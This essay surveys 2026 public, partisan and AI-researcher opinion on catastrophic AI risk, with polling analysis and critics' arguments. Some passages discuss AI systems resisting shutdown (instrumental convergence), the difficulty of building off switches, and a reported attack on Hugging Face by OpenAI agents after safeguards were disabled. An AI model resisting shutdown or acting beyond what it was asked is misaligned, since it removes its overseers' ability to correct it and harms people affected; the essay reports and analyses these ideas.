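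Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) contains the best evidence that some Republicans followed him. Navigator, which polls for progressives, found that AI's net favourability (the share of people who view it favourably minus the share who view it unfavourably) rose among Republicans from −1 in September to +15 in the first days of October, after the summit. Among all Americans it rose by 10 points. If Republicans made up about two-fifths of the sample, it rose by only about 6 points among everyone else.

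There are reasons to doubt that Trump caused the rise. Republicans had stood at +17 in December 2025, so September may just have been a bad month for AI that soon passed. Results for smaller groups also vary more by chance. If each survey included 400 Republicans, the margin of error on a change in this balance would be about 13 points, not far short of the 16-point change Navigator measured. And 59% of Americans had heard little or nothing about the renaming order.

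People who like AI may also take its dangers seriously. The Republican figure on pace in late September was within 2 points of July's. *Democrat and Republican Politicians Are Both Terrified* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a mid-September Politico poll that asked more than 2,000 adults to imagine they were developing AI and saw signs that it could destroy humanity. 55% of Republicans and 66% of Democrats said they would stop and hope that other labs did the same. Perhaps more surprisingly, 38% of all respondents said they would carry on.

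No poll therefore clearly shows Republican voters adopting the president's view of the risk. The polls fit better with Democrats moving away from him. To test whether Trump sways Republicans on this, a pollster would have to question the same Republicans before and after he gives a speech, or show his words to a random half of a sample and compare the halves.

Trump's approval on AI was low throughout. In UMass Poll's *Just 1 in 9 Americans Support AI Data Center Construction* (2026), 57% said in September that he had handled the issue poorly, up 7 points since March, and 23% said he had handled it well. In the November Reuters/Ipsos survey that EconoTimes reported, 56% of registered voters disapproved and 26% approved. Disapproval was higher in the AP-NORC poll, at 67%, but nearly everyone in that poll gave an opinion. *More voters sour on Trump's defiant populism* (Zapler, 2026) listed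 AI, the Iran war and tariffs among the issues on which Trump had taken positions at odds with voters.

### Factions on the right

The Republican coalition includes the people who gain most from fast AI development and some of those who most dislike it. Investors such as David Sacks and the firm Andreessen Horowitz want light regulation. Populists such as Steve Bannon want the government to approve the most powerful models before release, and the Congress of Christian Leaders has signed a declaration alongside PauseAI. The investors fear losing to China. Populists resent the power of technology companies, and religious conservatives also tend to worry that machines will take over roles that belong to humans.

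A poll from May suggests that Bannon's position has less support among Trump's most devoted voters than among his other voters, and that the investors speak for more than themselves. According to *Poll: Job losses, China threats split GOP on Trump's AI agenda* (2026), 54% of Trump voters who don't identify with his MAGA movement would put safe, well-regulated AI first even if China developed faster. MAGA voters split evenly, with 42% for safety and 42% for speed. They were also more likely to say the administration had done enough to ensure that the US leads the world in AI (55%, compared with 43% of the other Trump voters).

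The simplest explanation is that MAGA voters trust Trump, and Trump wants AI developed quickly. If so, Bannon's side disagrees with its own base as well as with the investors. But it could win quickly if Trump changed his mind, because voters who follow him would have little reason to resist.

The same voters are not fond of the industry. In the UMass poll, the strongest MAGA supporters opposed a data centre in their own community by 42% to 25%, and Republicans as a whole opposed one by 52% to 18%. Demand Progress found in November 2025 that 58% of Republican likely voters did not trust technology companies to give safety enough weight. Navigator Research found that Republicans viewed Elon Musk favourably by a net 31 points and Mark Zuckerberg unfavourably by a net 12. Musk's higher rating probably reflects his politics, since both men run companies that build AI.

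Republican support for safety depends heavily on whether a poll mentions China. In *Trump and AI*, which didn't mention China, 73% of Republicans chose safety. In a May poll where choosing safety might mean that China developed AI faster, 54% of non-MAGA Trump voters and 42% of MAGA voters chose it. The two polls sampled different people four months apart, so the drop can't all be attributed to China. But the drop suggests that Trump picked the argument most likely to work on his own side.

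### Factions on the left

Democrats agree more on the danger of AI than on how to talk about it. Rothschild (2026) wrote in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* that Democrats stressed the urgency of the issue without a shared plan. Bernie Sanders, an independent who votes with Democrats, leads with loss of control and wants to ban superintelligence. Others on the left prefer to lead with job losses, electricity bills and the power of billionaires, and some suspect that talk of extinction flatters AI companies and distracts from the harm those companies already do.

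Voters mostly don't choose between the two kinds of harm. The earlier Pulse surveys found that people who worry about one tend to worry about the other, and that reducing AI risk drew fairly even support from the two parties. The choice matters more when Democrats want Republican votes. In AP-NORC's poll, similar shares of both parties thought it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control and to protect workers, but Democrats rated the environment higher and Republicans rated competing with China higher.

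So the present harms don't form a single block. Job losses worry Republicans about as much as Democrats, while environmental damage is the more partisan subject. Human control, the theme closest to extinction, also has support from both sides. A Democrat who wanted a Republican co-sponsor would do better to combine workers with human control than to choose between extinction and present harms, and better with either than with pollution. (Data centres are an exception, because many Republicans object to them for reasons of land and cost.)

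### Which party people trust

In a September New York Times/Siena poll, voters trusted Republicans more than Democrats on AI, by 42% to 40%. It was the only issue in the poll on which Republicans led. Two weeks later AP-NORC found the parties almost level, with fewer than half of adults choosing either party, and in October Navigator found a clear Democratic lead. Most of the disagreement between the polls comes from the answer options they gave respondents.

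| Poll, 2026 | Trust Democrats more | Trust Republicans more | All other answers | Democrats' share of those who chose a party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, April | 51% | 46% | 3% | 53% |
| New York Times/Siena, September | 40% | 42% | 18% | 49% |
| AP-NORC, September | 23% | 21% | 56% | 52% |
| Navigator Research, October | 32% | 23% | 44% | 58% |

AP-NORC's poll let people say that they trusted both parties equally or neither, and 39% said neither. In Fox's poll, nearly everyone chose one of the two parties. Carol, the invented bookkeeper, would name the party she usually votes for if asked to choose which of the two would handle AI better, but she would say "neither" if that were an option.

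The same thing happens with loyal partisans. Fox News reported that 84% of Republicans in its poll chose their own party and 13% chose the Democrats. Ortutay and Sanders reported that in the AP-NORC poll, only about half of each party's supporters thought their own party was better equipped, and roughly 3 in 10 trusted neither.

Most of the difference disappears in the last column. Among people who chose a party, the first three polls all put Democrats between 49% and 53%, and none of those leads is larger than chance could produce. In AP-NORC's poll, for example, the gap is 2 points, with a margin of error of nearly 4. The exception is Navigator, where the Democrats' 9-point lead is too large to be chance, even with a sample of only 1,000. But Navigator asked whether people trusted "Trump and Republicans", and including the president's name probably reduced support for his party.

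The share of people who prefer neither party on AI is more striking than either party's lead. Navigator found that 44% trusted neither party on AI or were unsure, compared with 20% on immigration and 26% on jobs and the economy. The Washington Times (2026) had reported a similar lack of trust in both parties from an NBC News poll in March. Trump's poor ratings on AI have not produced matching confidence in Democrats. Two-thirds of AP-NORC's respondents disapproved of his handling of AI, but fewer than a quarter thought Democrats would do better.

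Democrats, the party young people prefer, may be the closest to owning AI as a political issue. In the Times/Siena poll, Democrats led on AI by 32 points among voters under 30, and Republicans led by 15 points among those aged 45 to 64. Men favoured Republicans by 14 points and women favoured Democrats by 6. Young people and women are more hostile to AI than other groups, but they lean Democratic on most issues, so their preference for Democrats on AI may have little to do with AI itself.

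### How candidates talked about AI

AI was a new subject for most congressional campaigns. The law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026) reports that candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, utility bills blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots. It does not list loss of control over AI among these themes. Candidates had evidently noticed that the public was worried, and chose the worries that voters could connect with their pay, their bills or their children.

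Wilkins argued that politicians in both parties were terrified of crossing the AI industry, which can spend heavily against anyone who wants regulation. The standard example was Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had sponsored a law on the safety of the most advanced models. When he ran for Congress, the industry made him a top target, and he lost. His loss doesn't prove that the industry's money caused it, but it may still make other candidates more cautious.

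In an October Reuters/Ipsos poll, most respondents said that neither Trump's administration nor Congress was taking AI's risks seriously enough, according to Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don't Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026). *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a September poll of 1,502 registered voters, commissioned by Bores's new organisation. Half said AI was moving too fast, but AI ranked last among 13 issues they cared about. The result is more credible because the organisation had good reason to hope AI would rank higher. It weakens Wilkins's inference from the Politico poll that a candidate who favoured AI would lose badly to one who opposed it, since that would follow only if people voted on AI.

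### The November results

Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins on 3 November. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) judged that AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. It also judged that the industry's campaign groups had done poorly and the pro-safety groups had done well.

AI probably decided few votes. Few voters ranked it among their top issues, and most had no settled view of which party to trust with it. Democrats also led by 7 points on the economy, 8 on the cost of living and 10 on the deficit in the Times/Siena poll, so they could expect to win without any help from AI. A small effect could still have changed the result of a close race. If 2% of voters in a district switched sides over AI, all in the same direction, the margin would move by 4 points.

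The groups' records are harder to interpret. A group that endorsed 20 candidates, each with an 80% chance of winning anyway, would expect 16 winners without having persuaded anyone. In a Democratic landslide, a group that backed more Democrats would look more effective than one that backed more Republicans. To measure the groups' influence, a researcher would compare the races where they spent money with similar races where they didn't, or check whether their candidates did better than forecast.

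Politicians may not wait for that analysis. If they believe the industry's money failed, they will be less afraid to support regulation, whether or not they are right. Earlier in the year, people drew the opposite lesson from Bores's defeat on equally thin evidence.

Voters did decide one AI question directly. CNBC counted 41 local ballot measures in 10 states that would restrict data centres, and voters sided against the data centres in nearly all of them, Political Wire reported in November. This is the clearest case of AI determining how people voted, but it is weak evidence of support for AI safety. People who opposed local data centres in the UMass poll mentioned the environment, land use, utility bills and a general distrust of AI and the industry. Only the last is close to the movement's argument, and someone can distrust the industry without expecting AI to cause a global catastrophe.

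### What lawmakers think

There seems to be no recent public survey of members of Congress or their staff about catastrophic risk from AI. This is a serious gap, since the views of a few hundred legislators matter more to the movement's demands than those of any national sample. Legislators' public statements are a poor substitute for a survey, because members who privately fear extinction have reasons to talk about utility bills instead, and members can sign a letter about extinction without ever having thought about it.

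Votes are somewhat better evidence. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a Republican budget bill. Nearly every senator was willing to vote against something the industry wanted. But they could have done so for many reasons, including states' rights and laws to protect children, without believing that AI could cause a catastrophe.

An anonymous survey of congressional staff could separate these motives by asking how likely they think a catastrophe is, which policies their member would support, and how much they expect that support would hurt the member at the next election. The new Congress makes the answers more urgent. WilmerHale expects AI to top the congressional agenda, with hearings and subpoenas, and Transformer thought strong legislation had become much more likely. Any bill would still need Trump's signature, or enough Republican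 votes to override his veto.

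## AI researchers

AI researchers have answered many more survey questions about catastrophic risk than members of Congress have. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has led four large surveys of them since 2016. AI Impacts published the latest, from 2024, in 2026. It covered 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at big AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation, according to Alexander's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026). Over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and 72% thought safety research should have a higher priority.

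These are high numbers from people who know the technology, and since few of them work for AI companies, their answers are hard to dismiss as advertising. But the questions were about the risk and research, so the answers don't show what the researchers think of the movement. More safety research is also one of the mildest things the movement asks for. Researchers can support it without giving anything up, and they might receive grants for it.

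### Response rates and wording

How much weight such a survey deserves depends partly on who didn't respond. AI Impacts' *FAQ* covers the 2023 round and describes the other rounds as very similar. Grace's team wrote to about 20,000 authors from six leading publication venues, and 2,778 took part, a response rate of 15%. A commenter under Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) suspected that researchers who weren't worried about AI had been less likely to open the survey.

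AI Impacts has fairly good answers to the concern about selection bias in its survey. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", participants were paid, and about 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end. Respondents who had thought little or very little about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave a median risk estimate of 5%, the same as respondents overall, so AI safety enthusiasts can't have produced that figure by flooding the survey.

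The 85% who didn't answer could still differ in some way nobody measured. Suppose half of those who answered gave at least a 10% chance of extinction, but only a quarter of the others would have. The true share would be about 29%, which is still a lot of AI researchers. The bias could also run the other way. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may attract too many optimists about the field. AI Impacts found that people who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were less likely to respond and gave higher estimates of the risk.

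The wording of a question also affects researchers' answers. AI Impacts randomly assigned respondents to one of three versions of its extinction question, one of which was limited to the next hundred years, and asked everyone another question about "extremely bad" outcomes. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports that the share who gave a probability of at least 10% in 2023 ranged from 38% to 51% across these questions. Even if only 650 people had answered each version, the margin of error on that 13-point gap would be between 5 and 6 points, so the wording made a real difference.

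Some critics object to every version of the question. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argued that asking for a probability of extinction makes the danger seem greater than it is. Randomly assigning respondents to different versions can't test this, because every version asks for a probability.

### What a median can hide

Journalists often summarize these surveys with the median, the middle answer when all the answers are put in order. A median of 5% doesn't necessarily mean that researchers broadly agree the risk is small but real, as two invented groups of nine researchers show.

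| | Chance of extinction each person gives (%) | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 4, 4, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 6, 6 | 5% | 5% | Nobody |
| Group B | 0, 0, 0, 1, 5, 10, 20, 40, 70 | 5% | 16% | 4 of 9 |

Two groups can have the same median estimate of AI risk even if one agrees and the other is badly split. AI researchers look much more like the split group. In AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, a quarter of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at zero and 48% put it at 10% or more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that one version of a 2023 survey question about extinction got a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

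The median can also jump when hardly anyone has changed their mind. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median may well be 5% if 48% of them say 10% or more, but it is at least 10% if 51% do. A newspaper could then report that researchers' fear has doubled.

| Round | Respondents | Median | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 738 | 5% | 48% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 5% or 10%, depending on wording | 38% to 51%, depending on wording |
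| 2024 | 1,580 | At least 10% | Over half |

The 2024 median can be derived from the last column. Researchers may have grown somewhat more worried between 2022 and 2024, or hardly more worried at all. The median seems to show a clear rise, but one version of the question had already passed the halfway mark in 2023, and the phrase Alexander quotes appears in all three versions. Support for more safety research rose only slightly, from about 70% in 2023, as DailyAI reported, to 72%.

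It is also unclear how literally the researchers meant their percentages. In 2023 more than half said "substantial" or "extreme" concern was warranted about six AI scenarios, including false information and worsening inequality. The blog post *AI Impacts Survey* found it contradictory to put the chance of extinction at 10% without being extremely concerned about it.

### What worries researchers most

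A second large survey from 2024 initially seems to contradict the first. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports 4,260 usable responses, about 4% of the 99,516 people invited, all of whom had written AI papers. It sorts their answers to an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", into categories. Only 3% of respondents named existential risk, and another 4% named alignment and control. Malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%) were each named more often.

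O'Donovan and colleagues called the 3% a corrective to AI safety's focus on long-term, speculative risks. The figure does show that extinction isn't at the front of most researchers' minds, but not that they think it unlikely. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 10% may well name fraud instead, because it is already happening. Similarly, some voters in Jain's poll thought extinction likely but had other priorities.

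Experts' concerns are spread across many risks, even when each expert can name several. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to choose the three of 24 risks that most concerned them for the years 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of experts, and 21.6% chose dangerous capabilities. Random choices would have given each risk about 12.5%. The five-year limit probably led fewer experts to choose more distant dangers.

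Researchers at the companies have also taken a public position on the pace of development. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement released in July, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down, so that the option exists. This is milder than urging the White House to slow the companies down, which is how Pirate Wires described it. The statement's 1,171 signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. In November, Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported a survey in which more than half of the researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop frontier development. Such a majority can consist mostly of people who prefer slowing down to stopping, as it did among the American public in Quinnipiac's September poll.

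### Researchers compared with the public

In April 2025 Pew published two surveys, one of the American public and one of 1,013 AI experts. According to O'Donovan and colleagues' summary, the experts were more optimistic about AI, but both groups wanted more regulation.

In the paper's comparison with British surveys from 2023, researchers were much more optimistic about AI than the public. Among researchers, 87% thought AI's benefits at least matched its risks, compared with 57% of the British public. Fewer than 1% of researchers thought AI could have no positive impact on people's lives, compared with 36% of the public. The two groups were much closer on harms, and both put disinformation, the use of data without consent and cybercrime at the top. The exact gaps are unreliable because the researchers came from 92 countries and answered a year later, but those in Britain gave broadly similar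 answers to the rest.

Researchers seem to differ from the public mainly in how much good they expect. In another survey that O'Donovan and colleagues cite, 41% of AI scientists saw both high risks and high benefits, about twice the share of the public. A researcher can therefore be optimistic about AI without being sceptical about AI safety.

In a later comparison, from spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives a median of 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. Superforecasters, people with excellent records of prediction, said 2028. If this pattern holds for AI in general, the public expects slower progress than the experts do but is less hopeful about AI, and persuading people that AI is advancing quickly might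 worry them more.

### Tool or agent

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with graduate training, publications or work experience in machine learning. Two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers. The response rate to Field's emails was about 10%, and most of the safety researchers came from the Cambridge fellowship programme that funded the study.

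Participants rated nine statements, and their answers fell into two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn them off, and that warnings of catastrophe are overstated. They also wanted advanced AI sooner. Those who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent expected sufficiently advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

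Many participants didn't belong clearly to either camp. Although 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. Holding both views is reasonable, but it means the 77% includes many people who think the movement exaggerates.

Field also asked how well participants knew four ideas from the safety literature.

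| Idea | Know it well or fairly well | Never heard of it, or only heard of it |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment problem | 47% | 33% |
| Scalable oversight: supervising AI that is more capable than people | 23% | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence: very different goals leading to the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on | 21% | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition: having AI pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser | 8% | 77% |

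Field's abstract describes the 21% as the share who had heard of instrumental convergence, which makes experts look more ignorant than they were. People can also know a field without knowing every term in it. Of those surveyed, 41% had at most heard of Markov random fields, a textbook topic in machine learning.

### Whether unfamiliarity causes doubt

People who knew the safety concepts were more worried. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Field concluded that some scepticism may come from not knowing the research rather than from disagreeing with it.

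This link is weaker than it sounds. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, which accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that belief. Safety researchers may also explain much of the gap over the off switch. About 26 people knew scalable oversight well, and about 4 of them trusted the switch. If ten of the 26 were safety researchers and none of those ten trusted it, then 4 of the other 16 did, or 25%. With so few people, chance could explain the remaining gap between 25% and 41%.

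Even a solid link between familiarity with AI safety ideas and concern about the danger could run in either direction. Someone who thinks the danger is absurd has little reason to read about it, and someone who is already worried will pick up the vocabulary. Field's survey included a small experiment that could have helped show which comes first. Each participant read one of four passages, assigned at random. Three were warnings about technology, and the fourth was a WIRED article that didn't mention existential risk. Those who read the warnings became slightly more concerned, but the change could have been due to chance, and reactions to all four passages were similar.

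That is weak evidence against the idea that doubters just need to hear the argument. But only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 per passage, and five minutes with an excerpt doesn't teach much. AI Impacts found that people who had barely thought about the subject gave the same median as everyone else, which is stronger evidence because the sample was much larger. Field's correlation probably arises at least partly because doubters don't read the literature. To settle the question, someone would have to offer a full course on AI safety to a random half of a group of doctoral students and compare the two halves a year later.

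### The sceptics' objections

Well-known researchers disagree as much as the survey respondents do. Field cites Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 99%, and Yann LeCun, who puts it below 1%. LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both of whom now campaign about the danger.

A common objection is that advanced AI is too far off to worry about, and 42% of Field's participants agreed. This objection has become weaker. Between the 2022 and 2023 AI Impacts surveys, the median date by which researchers gave a 50% chance of human-level AI moved from 2060 to 2047. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress and found that AI experts had underestimated its pace, and that the public and superforecasters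 had underestimated it even more. Company leaders had overestimated it only slightly. Yet *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) had found that the vast majority of expert forecasts fell far short of those leaders' warnings. Faster progress doesn't prove that AI will be dangerous, but it leaves researchers less time to find out whether it will be.

Other sceptics think today's methods will stop producing progress. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce human-level general intelligence. One of Field's participants mocked extending lines on graphs, which would eventually predict impossibly small transistors. Trends on graphs can mislead, but Todd finds that the main drivers of recent progress have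 all kept working so far. The danger also doesn't depend on current methods. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 safety experts for the research organisation FAR.AI, and four expected the first human-level AI to look quite different from today's systems.

A more fundamental objection is that AI is a tool without goals, a claim that 37% of Field's participants accepted. The traditional reply is instrumental convergence. Being turned off would hinder a system in pursuing almost any goal, so a capable system has a reason to prevent it, even if nobody gave it a wish to survive. This argument only applies to systems that pursue goals over time, and one participant objected that language models have no motivations of their own. Companies have since built agents on top of those models, including the swarm that attacked Hugging Face. The attack shows that software without human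 motives can do serious things nobody requested, though it doesn't show a drive to survive.

Some safety researchers don't rely on the traditional argument either. Jamie Bernardi told McLean that today's AI gets its abilities from huge amounts of human data, so if it comes to seek power, it may have learned to do so from us.

A third of Field's participants thought people could always just turn a bad system off. But the system might resist, and there is also a mundane problem, which Ben Cottier raised with McLean. Engineers design data centres to keep running through power cuts and other failures, so it takes work to build a fast and reliable way to shut a system down. Building such an off switch is one of the policies that the focus groups in Engagious's study supported.

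Finally, some researchers think the real danger is people. One of Field's participants worried about "evil corporations", and another about slow damage from fake news, inequality and autonomous weapons. Many safety researchers would agree with much of this, so the dispute is mostly about which danger deserves attention first. Some of the safety researchers McLean interviewed were more worried about extreme inequality or the collapse of institutions than about a sudden takeover.

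### What safety researchers regret

In McLean's interviews, held between March 2023 and February 2024, nine safety experts criticised their own movement for too much theory and eight for insularity. These counts are minimums, because not every topic came up in every interview.

Sceptics make a similar complaint about theory. Alex Turner criticised long arguments built on loose analogies, and accused the philosopher Nick Bostrom of mistaking a possible result of one training method for an inherent property of it. Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic researcher who later agreed with Jacob Coxon, defended the early theorists. He said they had no powerful general models to experiment on, and he now thinks the best work is all empirical. That is a good defence of the research, but a machine-learning researcher who found the theoretical arguments unconvincing years ago may never have looked at the newer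 evidence.

People criticized the movement as insular in several ways. Two regretted that it had dismissed researchers who study bias and other present harms, although both groups want many of the same things, such as independent audits. Two others wanted more contact with universities, since safety researchers publish much of their work on their own forums, where it gets less peer review. Jargon such as "p(doom)", shorthand for the probability of catastrophe, also puts newcomers off.

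Six people criticised the movement's messaging. Four thought some of its voices were too extreme or weird, while David Krueger thought people had been too timid about saying plainly that AI might take over. Three people thought it was a mistake to campaign for a pause, and one supported a pause.

Five people thought it was probably bad that OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind exist, although worries about safety helped to inspire all three. Daniel Filan compared this to the three biggest oil companies being founded by people who fear climate change. Three people also thought the movement was too close to these companies, whose employees may have reasons to want their own side to win and can't always speak freely about it. Adam Gleave suggested having more independent voices, for example in universities.

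The interviews include nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early and influential safety group, because nobody there was available. Several interviewees criticised the group.

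## Commentators who call the warnings hype, distraction or a bid for control

Some safety experts worry that their movement is too close to the AI companies. Hostile commentators go further and say that the warnings themselves serve those companies. After Jacob Coxon's resignation, they argued, often in the same article, that talk of doom advertises AI, distracts from present harms, and helps a few companies or governments control the technology.

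A critic can make all three accusations without any view on how dangerous AI is. Pinker, by contrast, has disputed the danger itself since his 2018 book. The difference matters because a company can profit from a true warning, so AI could still be dangerous even if every accusation about motives were correct.

### Doom as advertising

Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that "both feeds and feeds on hype". Richard Seymour applied it to Anthropic in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). He argues that anyone who believes a machine could wipe out humanity will also believe it is powerful enough to be worth a huge investment. Seymour doesn't accuse anyone of lying, and he accepts that Coxon and Evan Hubinger mean what they say. In his account, the danger becomes the reason to keep building, because reckless people will make the machine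 if careful people don't.

Seymour also thinks people who believe the warnings mistake a pattern in a language model's behaviour for a cause inside it. In his view, a model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat does. He may be right about the word "goal", but a machine without goals can still do harm when it malfunctions, as a thermostat with a stuck switch can overheat a house.

In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, published in the British magazine Prospect, Ball blamed the warnings on a myth more than a sales plan. The industry has spent years presenting its founders as super-smart men who build things nobody else can understand, and he thinks they now believe this themselves, so the danger becomes further proof of their genius. His main complaint is that journalists assume the people who make AI must know best what it will do. He quoted the linguist Emily Bender, who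 objected to "how expertise is being constructed" in the news about AI.

Josh Marshall, in Talking Points Memo's *Who Is Behind the AI/Existential Risk Scare?*, found it bizarre that the industry calls AI essential, inevitable and quite possibly fatal to everyone within a few years. He pointed to a subculture of effective altruists, longtermists and rationalists (a community devoted to clearer reasoning that took up AI risk early). Its members are common among both the people who build AI and those who warn about it.

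In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, first published by the British protest group Pull the Plug, Jones (2026) complained that Coxon and Hubinger gave no evidence and that reporters repeated their round numbers anyway. The complaint is fair about Hubinger's 10%, which was a personal estimate. Jones also wrote that there is no evidence of AI improving itself. That goes too far, because AI already does part of the work of building its successors.

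### Doom as a distraction

Lennard (2026) argued in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, an article for The Intercept, that whatever the executives believe, talk of extinction gives them a convenient way to avoid addressing the harms their products already do. She found the timing suspicious, because the warnings came just as people across the political spectrum were turning against data centres and AI bans were reaching classrooms.

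The timing is weak evidence. People had objected to AI for various reasons all year, so a warning in almost any month would have looked convenient, and Coxon chose the date. If the executives hoped to distract voters from data centres, November's ballot measures showed that they failed.

A narrower version of the accusation is harder to dismiss. In a second article, *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, Ball (2026) argued that frightening stories about machines hide the responsibility of the people who run them. News reports said the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had "gone rogue", a description that may keep readers from asking who was responsible. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell blamed the company's poor security, pointing out that OpenAI had turned off safeguards that normally prevent hacking and that its engineers had accidentally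 left the system a route to the internet.

The complaint about distraction is older than these articles. In 2016 Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo wrote in Nature of a "blind spot" in AI research, and worried that misguided fears would misdirect resources. The complaint became a standard reply in 2023, after the Future of Life Institute's letter calling for a pause and the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. Many who made it study AI ethics, a field concerned with harms such as bias, surveillance and bad working conditions.

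That June, Meredith Whittaker called the talk of extinction a "ghost story" that diverted attention from the problems regulation needs to solve. Deborah Raji said it distracted from problems that people could start work on at once. In Scientific American, Alex Hanna and Emily Bender also called it a distraction, said it served as advertising, and asked readers to focus on real harm rather than "end-of-humanity hype". Nature's editors made both points too, arguing that the talk suited technology companies and got in the way of effective regulation. In October Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, said that if people rank hypothetical harms above existing ones, money and legislators' attention will go to the hypothetical ones.

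Some legislators agreed. A report from Britain's House of Lords called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. The committee behind the Lords report still thought catastrophe could not be ruled out.

### Doom as a bid for control

Regulatory capture happens when firms shape the rules meant to restrain them, to their own advantage. In The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026), the conservative columnist Erick Erickson gave the example of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines for 40 years without ever approving a new major carrier. The Patriot Post's column *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) told AI companies to stop pretending they need relief from antitrust law "so you can form a cartel".

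Amodei's call for leading companies to agree on limits gave this accusation some basis, because antitrust law exists largely to stop competitors from agreeing to hold back. A safety pact can therefore look much like a cartel from outside. To tell them apart, an observer would have to check whether newcomers could join on equal terms and whether the members also fixed prices.

Left-wing critics of monopoly share the suspicion. In *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules*, first published the day before Amodei's essay appeared, Stoller (2026) argued that the more immediate danger was letting the people building AI decide how to govern it. Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) makes the libertarian case that fear of superintelligence leads to decisions that make AI less transparent and concentrate it in fewer hands. That argument doesn't depend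 on anyone plotting this outcome.

Others suspect the warnings are part of a much larger bid for control. In *The AI Doom Is Y2K, Climate Change, and COVID*, Strom (2026) compared the alarm to earlier scares that, in his view, gave elites more control. The New American, a magazine of the John Birch Society, which has warned of world government for decades, ran two articles within a week of Coxon's thread. In *The “Rogue AI” Scare*, Kyrylenko (2026) asked whether the scare was a "new globalist push". In *Is the AI Doomer Wave a Genuine Alarm*, Dragu (2026) asked whether more than a decade of warnings was an excuse for global control.

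The problem behind those headlines is real, though it doesn't require a conspiracy. Enforcing a worldwide ban on superintelligence would require inspecting data centres in every country that could build it, and an agency with that power could abuse it. People who want a ban need to explain who would oversee the inspectors.

The accusations are also in tension. Nature's editors thought talk of extinction hindered regulation, while Erickson thought it would bring regulation that suits big companies. Both can be right only if such talk leads to the wrong kind of rules, such as licences for powerful models but nothing about fraud or bias.

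### Scott Alexander's reply

In October the blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander answered all three accusations and called them "clearly false". He has a stake in the argument because he co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a superintelligent AI may exterminate humanity. Pinker notes that Alexander has put the chance of extinction by AI between one in five and one in three.

Alexander began with experts who don't work for big AI companies. He cited Grace's survey of mostly academic researchers, a majority of whom were worried, as well as Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, and people who made sacrifices to leave AI companies. Daniel Kokotajlo, for example, quit OpenAI in 2024 and refused to promise not to criticise it, even though refusing could have cost him $2 million in equity.

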